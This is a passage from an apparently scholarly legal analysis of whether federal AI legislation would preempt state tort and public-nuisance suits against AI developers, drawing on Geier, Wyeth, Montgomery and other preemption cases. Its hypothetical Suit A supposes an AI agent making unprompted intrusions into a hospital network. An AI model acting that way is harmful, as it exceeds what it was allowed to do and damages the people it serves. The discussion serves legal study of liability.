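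In *Geier*, the Supreme Court inferred from this sentence that the statute's express preemption clause did not reach tort suits, since otherwise there would be few such suits to save. The injured driver still lost on conflict preemption. The savings clause did not help her because, the Court wrote, "compliance" and "does not exempt" "sound as if they simply bar a special kind of defense", namely that meeting a federal standard automatically protects the manufacturer. If an AI bill copied those words, a developer could not escape Suit A just by showing that it had followed its federal safety plan, but it could still argue that the hospital's claim obstructed the federal scheme.

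The boat safety statute has a similar clause, 46 U.S.C. 4311(g), which supported the plaintiff's reading in *Sprietsma*. It preserves liability "at common law or under State law". The last four words are useful because some claims that lawyers group with the common law rest on statutes. State legislatures created the right to sue over a wrongful death, and Washington has a product liability act. The parents in Suit B are suing over their son's death, so if a bill saved only "liability at common law", the developer could argue that their claim is statutory. That argument would probably fail, because in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) the Supreme Court let a family's suit over a death go ahead even though the vehicle statute's clause mentions only common law. But the sponsor of a preemption bargain can't safely copy the boat act's extra words, because a penalty under California's SB 53 is also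 a liability "under State law".

### Clauses that name the claims

Congress wrote a much more thorough clause in 2016, when it overhauled the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal statute on industrial chemicals. Even without that clause, the act's preemption language is narrow. It stops states from enforcing a "statute, criminal penalty, or administrative action" on certain chemicals, and none of those terms naturally describes a negligence verdict. The savings clause, 15 U.S.C. 2617(g), protects common-law rights and any statute "creating a remedy for civil relief". It also provides that the act does not preempt claims for a death, a bodily injury, damaged property or any "other injury", whether the plaintiff relies on negligence, failure to warn, product liability, strict liability or "any other legal theory of liability".

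The clause also provides that no rule, risk evaluation or scientific assessment under the act is "dispositive in any civil action", whichever side it favors. Courts may still admit these documents as evidence, and the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, in *Toxic Tort and Environmental Litigation*, reads the act as allowing the Environmental Protection Agency's actions to influence the outcome of lawsuits. A manufacturer can show the jury that the agency found its chemical safe, and the plaintiff can try to show that the agency was wrong. The pesticide statute in *Durnell* has no comparable clause. If it had, Monsanto could have used the agency's view of glyphosate as evidence, but could hardly have argued that the approved label ended the case.

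Under a clause modeled on this one, both damages suits against AI developers would survive express preemption. The phrase "other injury" seems broad enough to cover the $15 million that the hospital in Suit A lost in canceled procedures, which is neither property damage nor personal injury. Suit C is less certain to survive because the state seeks only an order and no damages. The attorney general would rely on the clause's references to common-law rights and other legal theories, which do not require a claim for money.

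An older asbestos clause, in the U.S. Code's *State and Federal law*, is broader still. It preserves "any other State or Federal law, whether statutory or common", so it would protect all three test suits. But a preemption bargain could not use it, because it would also save the state AI statutes that the bargain is meant to displace.

The clause for over-the-counter drugs is much narrower. Congress barred states from imposing requirements on these drugs that differ from the federal ones, but in 21 U.S.C. 379r(e) it preserved any action or liability "under the product liability law of any State". Courts then have to decide which claims belong to product liability. In *Kanter v. Warner-Lambert* (2002), buyers of lice treatments sued under California consumer law, alleging that the labels overstated how well the products worked. They did not claim physical injury, and a California appeals court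 held that the clause did not save their case.

This wording would create problems for AI plaintiffs even where someone had died. If the court in *Raine* ruled that ChatGPT was not a product, the negligence claims could fail along with the strict liability claims, because OpenAI would argue that the clause did not cover negligence claims over a service. Suit A has a similar weakness, because the hospital complains partly that the developer failed to monitor its agent after release, which concerns the developer's conduct more than a defect in a product. Suit C would fall outside the clause altogether.

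### Clauses that preserve a state's "authority"

A clause can also protect a state's power to regulate without mentioning lawsuits. Before 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act preserved "the authority of any State" to establish or continue "regulation of any chemical substance". A legislature plainly uses that authority when it bans a solvent, but it is less clear that a jury does when it finds the solvent's maker negligent.

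The leading case on this kind of wording is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Shawn Montgomery had stopped his tractor-trailer at the side of an Illinois road when a truck veered off course and hit it. He lost his leg. Montgomery sued the driver, the trucking company (Caribe Transport) and the broker that had arranged the shipment, C.H. Robinson, which he accused of negligent hiring. Federal regulators had given Caribe a "conditional" safety rating, allegedly after finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. Montgomery argued that C.H. Robinson therefore knew, or should have known, that hiring Caribe was likely to cause accidents.

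The broker relied on a 1994 statute that deregulated trucking. It bars states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes or services of trucking companies and brokers, and it includes the same catch-all for provisions with the force of law that defeated Rabbi Ginsberg's suit against Northwest Airlines. But the preemption clause does not restrict the "safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". The lower courts held that this safety exception did not save Montgomery's claim. Other federal appeals courts had split on the question.

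On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Montgomery. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that common-law duties are part of a state's authority to regulate safety, and that negligent hiring imposes a duty to take care in choosing a contractor for dangerous work. She read "with respect to" to mean "concerns". A duty to choose a trucking company carefully concerns motor vehicles, most obviously the trucks that will carry the goods, so the exception saves the claim.

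C.H. Robinson, the broker, objected that this reading would leave the preemption clause with little or nothing to preempt. Barrett answered that many laws on prices and routes have nothing to do with safety and remain preempted. The broker's best argument relied on a neighboring subsection, which preempts state regulation of brokers' services *within* a state and has no safety exception. Congress would then have allowed suits over interstate trips but forbidden them over local ones, which is strange. Barrett admitted that the reason was not obvious, but thought it "better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute".

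Plaintiffs suing AI developers will overstate *Montgomery* when they cite it as holding that a state's "regulatory authority" includes its tort law, because nobody in the case disputed the point. The opinion introduces it with "All agree". At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in March, Justice Elena Kagan reminded the broker's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, that he had accepted it, and he did not object. Barrett cited an earlier decision in support, so the statement is more than a record of the parties' agreement, but the justices never had to answer a serious argument against it.

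The Court also assumed, without deciding, that the preemption clause reached negligent hiring, as a footnote in the opinion makes clear. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports this assumption as a finding.

The U.S. government (2026) filed a brief supporting the broker but accepted Montgomery's argument that the exception covers tort law, and it gave the best reasons for that reading. Its main reason was that the exception limits the preemption clause, so "regulatory authority" should be shorthand for whatever the clause would otherwise displace. If the clause reaches common-law duties, the exception should save them too. The government added that it would be odd for the survival of a state's duty to depend on which branch of the state's government created it. It also pointed out that trucking companies must carry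 insurance against judgments for negligent driving, which makes little sense if nobody can obtain such a judgment.

The symmetry argument would apply well to an AI bill that preempted state "requirements" and preserved state "authority" over some subject. It would be weaker if the bill preserved only the authority to "enact" or "adopt" laws, since courts do not enact laws. The old chemicals clause, which refers to establishing regulation, falls between these two.

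The Court's broad reading of "with respect to" should help plaintiffs when the clause preserves state authority over the *use* of AI. C.H. Robinson owned no trucks and hired no drivers, yet its choice of a carrier concerned the truck that hit Montgomery. The hospital in Suit A could likewise argue that a developer's failure to test an agent concerns the agent's later use. But the Court had already given the phrase the same meaning in the statute's preemption clause. If an AI bill preempts state law "with respect to" development, the developer can use that definition to show that a suit over an agent's behavior concerns how the developer trained it.

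Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed with the result but thought the case closer than Barrett's opinion suggested. He replied "Good point" to the broker's argument about local trips. Congress also required trucking companies, but not brokers, to insure against injuries, which suggested to him that it had not expected suits against brokers. But the statute's purpose persuaded him against preemption. He reasoned that Congress was deregulating prices and services and had left existing safety regulation, including tort suits, largely alone. Federal law did little to make brokers choose safe carriers, so preemption would have let them operate "in a black hole with no meaningful safety-related regulation".

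Kavanaugh's reasoning fits AI bills less well, because they *are* safety statutes and would impose federal duties on developers. A developer could therefore argue that they leave no black hole. That argument has some force for catastrophic risks, which the safety duties in the draft Great American AI Act target. It has much less force in Suit B, because those duties would do little for one teenager who stopped taking his medication.

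Kavanaugh also took the costs of liability more seriously than Barrett did. He expected brokers who had acted reasonably to win most suits, but accepted that litigation and insurance would still cost them money and that consumers would pay part of it. He wrote that the brokers could ask Congress and the President to change the law.

### Clauses that preserve "generally applicable" law

The draft Great American AI Act would spare generally applicable laws. Congress used the same phrase in ERISA, the 1974 statute on employee benefits, which preempts much state law but exempts "any generally applicable criminal law of a State". In *Commonwealth v. Federico* (1981), Massachusetts's highest court read this exemption as protecting ordinary criminal laws, such as those against larceny, but not a statute that punished employers for failing to pay into benefit plans. Under that approach, a judge would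 ask whom a law singles out, and SB 53 clearly singles out frontier AI developers.

A negligence verdict is harder to classify. The duty of reasonable care applies to everyone. But if the jury in Suit A finds that the developer should have tested its agent for unprompted intrusions, other developers will treat the verdict as a rule about testing AI agents, while people in other industries will not. Both sides can say they are applying the statute's words, but they disagree about whether to look at the general duty or at what that duty requires of this defendant.

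Plaintiffs will want the court to look at the duty. Their best authority may be *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a free-speech case. Two Minnesota newspapers promised a campaign worker, Dan Cohen, that they would not name him as a source, but they did, and he lost his job. Cohen sued under promissory estoppel, a judge-made doctrine that enforces some promises even without a contract. The newspapers argued that the First Amendment protected their decision to publish. The Supreme Court held that promissory estoppel was "a law of general applicability" because it did not single out the press, even though Cohen's claim was entirely about how newspapers treat their sources. *Cohen* was not a preemption case, but the Court applied nearly the same phrase to a common-law claim. *Altria*, where a general ban on deception did not become a rule about smoking, supports the same reading.

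Developers will want the court to look at how a general law applies in the particular case. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), state attorneys general planned to enforce general consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. They argued that the Airline Deregulation Act preempted only state laws aimed at airlines. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a state could otherwise undermine the federal scheme through the "particularized application of a general statute". The U.S. government relied on *Morales* in its *Montgomery* brief to argue that courts should examine how a general rule applies in the case, "not the generic rule in the abstract".

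The arbitration cases give developers a second argument. The Federal Arbitration Act makes arbitration agreements enforceable, but preserves the grounds on which courts can refuse to enforce any contract. These "generally applicable contract defenses", as the Supreme Court calls them, include fraud and unconscionability, which lets a judge strike down grossly unfair terms. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Court held that California could not use unconscionability to invalidate many consumer arbitration agreements that ruled out class actions. The defense was general, but California's courts had applied it in a way that interfered with arbitration. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the Court rejected a Kentucky rule about powers of attorney as "too tailor-made to arbitration agreements", even though the state court had framed it more broadly.

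*Riegel* does little to settle this question. A federal regulation exempted state requirements of "general applicability" from preemption under the medical device statute, but the Court thought consulting it could add "nothing to our analysis but confusion".

The plaintiffs' reading seems better when Congress has written the exception itself. The airline statute in *Morales* had no exception for general laws, and the Court refused to invent one. Every lawsuit applies a general rule to a particular defendant. If that were enough to make the rule specific to AI, an exception for generally applicable law would save no claim against a developer, and Congress would have had no reason to include it.

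The arbitration cases remain a danger, though, because the exception did exist there. They suggest that a claim becomes more vulnerable as a state's courts turn a general duty into detailed rules for one industry. A judge who tells the jury in Suit A to decide whether the developer took reasonable care applies the same law that governs surgeons. A state supreme court that announced a duty for every frontier developer to check its customers' identities would be acting more like Kentucky's court. The clause probably saves Suit B, since the parents use the ordinary test for a defective design, even though their proposed safer design makes sense only for a chatbot. Suit C is the most vulnerable because, although public nuisance is a general doctrine, the order that the state requests would set conditions on who may use a model's hacking abilities.

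### Silence

If a bill has no savings clause, plaintiffs must argue that their claims fall outside the preempting words. If those words include "requirement", any claim within the bill's subject will probably fail under *Riegel*. Claims at the edge of the subject may do better, as passengers' claims have under the Airline Deregulation Act, which has no safety exception.

That act preempts state law related to airline "service", but federal appeals courts have allowed suits over runaway beverage carts, badly stowed luggage and tripping hazards. In *Charas v. Trans World Airlines* (1998), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that "service" means carrying passengers between places at particular times, and does not include pushing a drinks cart down the aisle. The U.S. government warned in *Montgomery* against turning such decisions into an unwritten exception for every personal injury. But it had told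 the Supreme Court in its earlier *Wolens* brief that the act was unlikely to preempt safety-related injury claims, because a neighboring provision required airlines to carry insurance against them. A bill that required AI developers to carry liability insurance would give plaintiffs a similar, though indirect, argument.

The Supreme Court has not settled the airline question. During argument in *Montgomery*, Justice Barrett said she was "very skeptical" that the trucking statute's preemption clause, which resembles the airline one, covered the claim. Montgomery's lawyer, Paul Clement, urged her to leave that issue for a later case and decide this one on the safety exception, which the Court then did.

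The trucking statute's provision on shipments within one state shows the effect of omitting a savings clause. According to Kavanaugh, all agreed that an injured person could not sue a broker for arranging such a shipment. The majority did not rule on that provision and left open whether Congress had the power to enact it. If the plastic pots had been traveling between two towns in Illinois, Montgomery could have suffered the same injury through the same carelessness, with no savings clause to rely on.

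## Third step: can a saved claim still conflict with the federal scheme?

A developer can raise conflict preemption even against a claim that Congress has expressly saved. A savings clause usually limits a statute's express preemption, but conflict preemption comes from the Supremacy Clause, which displaces state law that contradicts federal law even when the statute doesn't say so. Alexis Geier, for example, persuaded the Supreme Court that the vehicle safety statute's preemption clause did not reach her suit against Honda, but the Court still found it preempted because it conflicted with federal law.

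Obstacle preemption, in which a state law obstructs Congress's purpose, is probably a greater danger to suits against AI developers than impossibility preemption, in which a developer cannot obey both state and federal law. A federal AI statute will seldom forbid a safety precaution, but a good lawyer can describe any statute's purposes broadly and argue that a suit obstructs them.

### The airbag case

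In 1992 Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia law for negligent and defective design.

The federal rule then in force, issued in 1984, required manufacturers to install "passive restraints" in only 10 percent of their 1987 cars. These are devices, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, that protect occupants without any action on their part. Manufacturers could choose which device to use, and Honda had met its 10 percent with other cars. The required share rose to 25 percent the next year, then 40 percent, and finally to all new cars built after September 1, 1989.

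The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion held that the savings clause did not "bar the ordinary working of conflict pre-emption principles". Otherwise, Breyer reasoned, a jury could hold a carmaker liable for installing windshield fittings that a federal rule required. He accepted that Congress could allow such conflicts by statute, but saw no sign that it had done so here. A sponsor who wants an AI bill to allow them would have to state that in the bill's text.

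The existence of a conflict depended on why the Department of Transportation had given manufacturers a choice. In the early 1970s it had let them install a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress forbade the department to require it. The department feared a similar backlash if it required airbags in every car. Airbags could injure small children, and the department estimated that replacing one would cost $800, so some owners might not replace them. A mix of devices would also produce data on which worked best and give manufacturers time to invent cheaper ones.

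The rule therefore "deliberately sought variety", as Breyer put it. A state-law duty to put airbags in every car like Geier's would have defeated both the variety and the gradual schedule. The government made the same argument in its brief, and the Court gave it some weight. Honda could have paid damages and kept its design, but that didn't help Geier, because the Court ordinarily assumes that companies comply with state duties. By the same reasoning, the hospital in Suit A could not avoid a conflict by arguing that the developer could pay $40 million and change nothing.

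Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought that tort suits would not have frustrated the rule. The risk of liability before 1984 had not led manufacturers to install airbags widely, which was why the department needed a rule. Lawsuits also take years, so the phase-in would be over before any verdict could disrupt it. Geier's crash happened almost three years after the phase-in ended. And a verdict against Honda would not have required airbags, since the jury might have accepted some other passive restraint. Stevens also pointed out that the statute defined every safety standard as a minimum.

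The dissent better explains how lawsuits affect manufacturers, but the majority's approach remains the law. That approach is narrower than it may look, because the government had conceded that a claim about one model's particular design might not conflict with the rule. The hospital in Suit A would therefore be wise to argue that this particular agent needed monitoring because of how it behaved in tests, and to avoid asking for a rule that would cover every agent on the market.

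### A choice of seat belts and an approved drug label

Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case under the same statute, the same savings clause and a later version of the same rule, and ruled for the family that sued. Another vehicle had struck the Williamsons' minivan head-on. Thanh Williamson, who was sitting next to the aisle in the back and had only a lap belt, died. Two members of her family, who had lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. Federal rules let manufacturers install either kind of belt in that seat, so holding Mazda liable for not installing the safer one would take away that choice, as in *Geier*.

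All eight justices who took part nevertheless rejected preemption. The department had allowed lap belts mainly because it doubted that lap-and-shoulder belts were worth their cost in inner seats, and it neither feared a backlash nor wanted a mix of devices. Breyer, again writing for the Court, noted that most federal safety rules probably reflect some judgment about cost. If that were enough to preempt tort suits, every minimum standard would become a maximum. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that courts should find preemption only where an agency's goal depends on companies having a choice.

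Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the savings clause settled the case by itself. He observed that the text of the rule gave manufacturers a choice in both cases, and that the only difference was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. The criticism is fair, because to predict what a court will do, a lawyer has to read years of agency explanations and guess which reasons the judges will consider important.

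In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label on Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug. A clinic gave Diana Levine the drug by an injection meant for a vein, but it entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned of that danger but did not specifically warn against injecting the drug directly, even though using a drip nearly eliminates the risk. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

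Wyeth argued that it could not have changed an approved label. The Court disagreed, because an FDA regulation let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before seeking approval. The agency could still have rejected the change, but Wyeth had no "clear evidence" that it would have. Levine had shown that at least 20 earlier injections of the drug had led to amputations, so the company had reason to strengthen the warning.

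Wyeth's second argument was that a jury should not be able to override an expert agency. Stevens, now writing for the majority, answered that Congress had known about drug lawsuits for 70 years and had never created a federal remedy to replace them. The FDA had 11,000 drugs to monitor, and manufacturers knew more about their products than the agency did. The FDA had also given little thought to whether direct injection was too dangerous. In 2006 the agency announced that its approvals preempted such suits, but the Court gave that statement no weight because the FDA had reversed its long-held view without a reasoned explanation or a chance for the states to comment.

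Wyeth would probably have had a better case for preemption if the FDA had considered and refused a stronger warning. Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that the agency might lawfully issue a specific regulation that set the maximum as well as the minimum warning for a label. A company also has a better case if it may not change its label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that federal law preempted warning claims against makers of generic drugs, who have to copy the brand-name label.

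*Wyeth* is especially useful to plaintiffs after *Durnell* because the drug statute, unlike the pesticide statute, has no express preemption clause for prescription drugs. If a savings clause takes Suit B outside an AI bill's preemption clause, the parents can argue that *Wyeth* governs and that approval of the chatbot's warning screen does not by itself preempt their claim. This argument helps them only if the developer could have added a warning without seeking approval first.

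Some justices would abandon obstacle preemption or sharply limit it. Thomas has rejected it since *Wyeth* because, in his view, it invites judges to enforce policies that Congress never enacted. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, was also wary of displacing state law based on purposes that do not appear in a statute's text. These three justices are not a majority, however, and Kavanaugh relied partly on Congress's purpose in *Montgomery*, though there it favored the plaintiff.

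### Claims that would undo the statute

Broader wording in a savings clause does not always protect a claim. The Communications Act of 1934 preserved existing remedies "at common law or by statute", without the references to compliance that weakened the clause in *Geier*. The clause still failed to save a claim by Central Office Telephone, which bought long-distance service from AT&T in bulk and resold it.

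According to Central Office, AT&T had promised to connect new customers quickly and split the charges on their bills in a particular way. The connections were slow and the bills were wrong. A jury awarded Central Office $13 million, which the judge cut to $1.154 million. But the statute required AT&T to file its prices and terms with the government and forbade it to give any customer a better deal. The filed terms promised only "every reasonable effort" to meet a due date and disclaimed responsibility for dividing the charges. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Company v. Central Office Telephone, Inc.*, Justice Antonin Scalia (1998) explained that enforcing the extra promises would give one customer the kind of advantage the statute prohibited.

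The U.S. Supreme Court held that the savings clause did not change that result. The Court has reasoned since 1907 that a savings clause cannot make its own statute "destroy itself", and it repeated the phrase in *Geier*. But the principle has limits. Chief Justice William Rehnquist (1998) stressed in a concurring opinion that Central Office's tort claim failed only because it repeated the contract claim.

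An AI developer might compare its published safety plan to AT&T's filed terms. The comparison is weak if the developer can add precautions freely. AT&T would have broken federal law by giving a customer more than its filed terms allowed, whereas a developer that tests its agents more thoroughly than its plan promises normally breaks no law. The comparison would be stronger under a bill that required developers to follow a filed plan exactly and prohibited changes without permission.

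A claim can also interfere with a federal agency's enforcement of its own rules. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the FDA had twice refused to clear a device made of bone screws and plates for spinal surgery. The manufacturer and its consultant then split the device into parts, gave them new names and applied again, this time for use in arms and legs. The FDA cleared them. Surgeons used the screws in patients' spines, and more than 2,000 lawsuits followed, many alleging that the consultant and the manufacturer had deceived the FDA.

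The Court thought these fraud claims would disrupt the FDA's work. Some companies might not apply at all, for fear of liability if doctors used a device for another purpose. Others might submit far more documents than the agency needed, so that no jury could later find that they had left something out. The FDA had its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and it needed discretion over when to use them. The Court did not apply the presumption against preemption, because a company's dealings with a federal agency are not a traditional subject of state law.

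If the developer in Suit A had falsely told the Commerce Department that it monitored its agents, the hospital could still sue over the missing monitoring, because the duty to monitor comes from negligence law and would exist even if the developer had never filed a report. The false report may help show that the developer knew monitoring mattered.

A lie told to a licensed verifier is harder to classify, because the verifier is a private business that has no prosecutors and no policy of its own to protect. But a federal statute would create and govern the relationship between developer and verifier, and that was one of the Court's reasons for finding preemption in *Buckman*. The developer's argument for preemption would be stronger if the bill let a federal agency punish false statements to verifiers.

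### Damages where states may not regulate

Karen Silkwood worked at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. In November 1974 plutonium contaminated her and her apartment, and days later she died in an unrelated car crash. Her estate sued Kerr-McGee under state law. The jury awarded $500,000 for personal injury, $5,000 for damaged property and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. An appeals court rejected the personal injury award because workers' compensation law covered that injury. The court also rejected the punitive damages because they competed with federal regulation of the plant.

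The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that second ruling in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), holding that federal law did not preempt the punitive award. The vote was five to four, according to *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, a page by Public Justice, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case. The second ruling still had considerable logic behind it. The Court had held in 1983 that only the federal government may regulate the safety of nuclear energy, and punitive damages are the form of damages most like regulation because their purpose is to change behavior.

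According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.*, the majority denied that Congress had meant to promote nuclear power even if that left injured people without adequate remedies. It also saw no conflict between the award and the government's power to impose civil penalties. Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that the jury had punished Kerr-McGee for unsafe practices, so the award regulated nuclear safety. That description is hard to dispute. The majority answered that Congress had known about the overlap and accepted it. The insurance system that Congress set up for nuclear accidents in 1957 assumed that victims would sue under state law.

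*Silkwood* is plaintiffs' best authority for the argument that Congress can bar a state from regulating an industry and still leave the industry liable in that state's courts. But the result depended on evidence of what Congress intended in one statute. The patients in *Buckman* relied heavily on *Silkwood*, and the Court distinguished it because Silkwood's estate had sued under an ordinary duty of care and Congress had shown that it wanted victims to have a remedy. In an AI bill, an insurance requirement would be evidence that Congress wanted victims to be able to sue under state law, while a federal fund to compensate them might suggest the opposite.

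### Disclosure duties and approval of risk controls

These cases depend on how specific a decision the federal government has made. A statute that only requires a developer to disclose its precautions does not specify which precautions are enough, so a jury that finds them inadequate does not contradict any federal decision. If a federal agency has examined the same precautions and found them adequate, the jury's verdict contradicts that finding, and the developer has a much stronger argument. The argument is strongest when the agency considered the precaution the plaintiff wants and rejected it for safety reasons.

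Suit A shows the difference. Suppose a federal act requires developers to publish a description of how they monitor their agents, and this developer truthfully says it does not monitor them after release. It could have obeyed both the act and state tort law by monitoring the agent and saying so. Its lawyers would argue that Congress required only disclosure so that companies could try different approaches. After *Williamson*, they would need evidence that the federal scheme depends on that variety. They might also cite *Buckman* to argue that companies will write vaguer descriptions if plaintiffs can read them to juries. That worry is reasonable, but *Buckman* concerned claims of lying to an agency, and the hospital is suing over carelessness. Most judges would probably let the suit go ahead.

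Now suppose an agency considers requiring the $2 million monitoring system and decides against it on cost. It estimates that an attack by an agent typically causes $20 million in losses. Since monitoring would cut the yearly chance of an attack by 8 percentage points, the agency values it at

0.08 × $20 million = $1.6 million a year,

which is less than it costs. The hospital's jury, looking at a $40 million loss, values the same system at $3.2 million. The two disagree about the numbers, but under *Williamson* a federal judgment that a precaution is not worth requiring does not by itself stop a jury from reaching a different conclusion.

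The agency might instead find that full monitoring would expose patients' medical records to the developer's staff, and so approve a plan under which the developer checks a random tenth of its agents' sessions and no more. A verdict for failing to monitor every session would then penalize the developer for obeying federal law, and a savings clause like the one in *Geier* would not save the claim. The hospital could still sue over the missing pre-release tests, unless the agency had also made a decision about those.

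Most real approvals would fall in between. An agency might find a developer's controls "adequate" without forbidding it to do more. If the agency had not considered unprompted intrusions, the hospital could rely on *Wyeth*. If it had considered monitoring and found it unnecessary, Breyer's separate opinion in *Wyeth* would help the developer. But the Court has not clearly settled how far such a finding preempts state claims when it appears in a decision about a single company.

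In Suit B, the parents say that the chatbot should have repeated its safety checks every 20 messages. That claim would not conflict with a federal duty to publish a description of the checks, or with a rule requiring a check at least every 100 messages. Even the majority in *Geier* accepted that plaintiffs can ask for more than a federal minimum. But the design claim would probably fail if the agency had found that distressed users stop reading warnings that appear too often, and had fixed the interval at 100 messages for two years while it collected data. Those reasons would be close to the ones behind the airbag rule, which were fear of a backlash and a plan to learn from experience. The parents could still claim that the developer hid its 25 percent failure rate in long conversations, as long as the developer was free to publish the figure.

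A bill that relies on licensed verifiers also raises the question of whether a private company's finding counts as a federal judgment. The rule in *Geier* went through a formal process and had the force of law, and the Court in *Wyeth* treated that as an important difference. A verifier's report would carry little weight for preemption if it confirmed only that a developer had followed its own plan, but more if the statute required verifiers to decide whether the plan was adequate and made their decision binding. The FRONTIER Act's provisions on assessments and emergency orders therefore need a close reading.

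An agency can also influence a close case long after it has made a rule. The government's brief helped Honda in *Geier* and the family in *Williamson*, and in each case it was consistent with the government's earlier arguments. An administration that wanted to protect AI developers could tell a court that lawsuits were obstructing its program. The court would be more likely to give that view weight if the agency had said so when it designed the program and had given the states a chance to object.

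### Obeying federal rules as a defense

A developer that loses on preemption can still argue to the jury, as a defense under state tort law, that it followed the federal rules. Preemption defeats a claim however careless the developer was, but compliance is usually only evidence of due care, and the jury can decide that a careful company would have done more. In *Wyeth*, the trial judge told jurors that they could consider the company's compliance with FDA requirements but that compliance did not prove the warnings adequate.

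Stevens made the same point in his *Geier* dissent. Honda's compliance with the airbag rule would have been admissible to show that its design was reasonable, and would presumably have counted against punitive damages, but it would not have guaranteed a win. As an example of rules that set only a bare minimum, Stevens cited the British lifeboat rules, which the *Titanic* met although its boats could carry only about half the people on board.

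How much the evidence helps a developer depends on what the federal rule required. In Suit A, a published safety plan would show that the developer disclosed its precautions, but the hospital would answer that disclosure did not protect its network. An expert's report on tests of the agent for unprompted intrusions would be much more persuasive. The same approval can therefore help a developer twice, first when it argues conflict to the judge and then, if that fails, as evidence for the jury.

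Legislators can also make compliance a complete defense to tort claims. Michigan did so for prescription drugs in 1995, generally barring product liability suits over FDA-approved drugs, and repealed the law in 2023. The protection did not apply if the manufacturer had misled the FDA, and federal appeals courts disagreed about whether *Buckman* preempted that exception. The Supreme Court split four to four on the question in *Warner-Lambert Co. LLC v. Kent* in 2008 and set no precedent. In its brief in that case, the U.S. Department of Justice emphasized that private parties have no right to enforce the federal drug statute.

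Congress could put a similar defense in an AI bill, perhaps as a "safe harbor" or as a presumption that a developer with a favorable assessment took reasonable care. A complete defense would end Suit A just as preemption would, even if another section provided that nothing in the act preempts the common law, because a court would probably apply the specific defense over the general provision. A presumption that the hospital could rebut would let the suit proceed but make it harder to win. Congress could deny the defense to developers that had misled their verifiers, and avoid Michigan's problem, by writing that exception into the federal statute and stating that state courts may apply it.

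## Fourth step: public nuisance suits and court orders against a developer

A savings clause that protects Suits A and B from preemption may not protect Suit C. The hospital and the parents are private plaintiffs asking for money. In Suit C, a state attorney general asks a court to tell a developer how to run its model, which looks much more like the state regulation that sponsors of a preemption bill want to stop.

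Such bills typically bar states from "enforcing" certain laws or requirements. If the hospital wins, the developer has to argue that a jury's verdict counts as enforcement by the state. It doesn't need that argument against an attorney general, because the state itself is suing. An abatement order also fits the word "requirement" better than a verdict does. Under *Bates*, a requirement is a rule that a company must obey, and a developer that disobeys an abatement order faces penalties for contempt. If the bill also mentions an "order", the developer can rely on that word directly.

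The attorney general would answer that no order exists when the suit begins, and that the state is then enforcing nuisance law, which covers blocked roads and polluted wells as well as AI. This argument is strong if the bill preempts only laws about AI, but weak if it preempts any "requirement" on the subject.

### Pollution that crosses a border

Most cases on whether a nuisance suit survives a federal statute involve federal environmental law. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), a paper mill on the New York side of Lake Champlain had a Clean Water Act permit and piped its waste toward the middle of the lake. Landowners on the other shore sued under Vermont nuisance law, seeking $20 million in compensation, $100 million in punitive damages and an order making the company rebuild part of its water treatment system.

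The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the Act preempted the landowners' claim under Vermont nuisance law but allowed them to sue under New York's. Under the Act, the state where pollution starts may set stricter limits than the federal ones, while a neighboring state can only advise on the permit. A Vermont judgment would have given Vermont control that Congress had denied it. The landowners cited a savings clause that preserved rights under "any statute or common law", but the clause began "Nothing in this section", so it did not stop other sections of the Act from preempting their claim.

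The Court also declined to treat damages differently from court orders. Without evidence that Congress wanted to split the remedies, it assumed that the whole claim was either preserved or preempted. A sponsor who wants to allow damages but forbid court orders therefore has to write that into the bill.

A developer in California might cite *Ouellette* to argue that only California's nuisance law can govern how it trains a model. The analogy is weak, because the Clean Water Act gave the source state a special role, while the draft Great American AI Act divides power between development and use, regardless of where a developer has its offices. Judges may still share the worry behind the decision, because a developer can pay damages in fifty states but can't obey two court orders that contradict each other.

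In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and three land trusts asked a federal court to make five power producers cap their carbon dioxide emissions and then cut them every year for at least a decade. They relied mainly on federal common law, which federal judges make in a few areas, including interstate pollution. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the Clean Air Act had displaced that law by giving the Environmental Protection Agency power over the emissions, whether or not the agency had used that power.

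Developers may argue that a federal AI statute would have the same effect as soon as an agency had power over their models. But the Court said Congress can displace federal common law without the clear evidence of purpose that courts look for before displacing state law, and it left open whether the plaintiffs could sue under state law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's other argument would apply more easily to AI. She thought an expert agency was better suited than a judge to set emission limits, since a judge cannot commission scientific studies or invite public comment on a proposed rule. A judge deciding whether a model's safeguards are adequate would have the same limitations.

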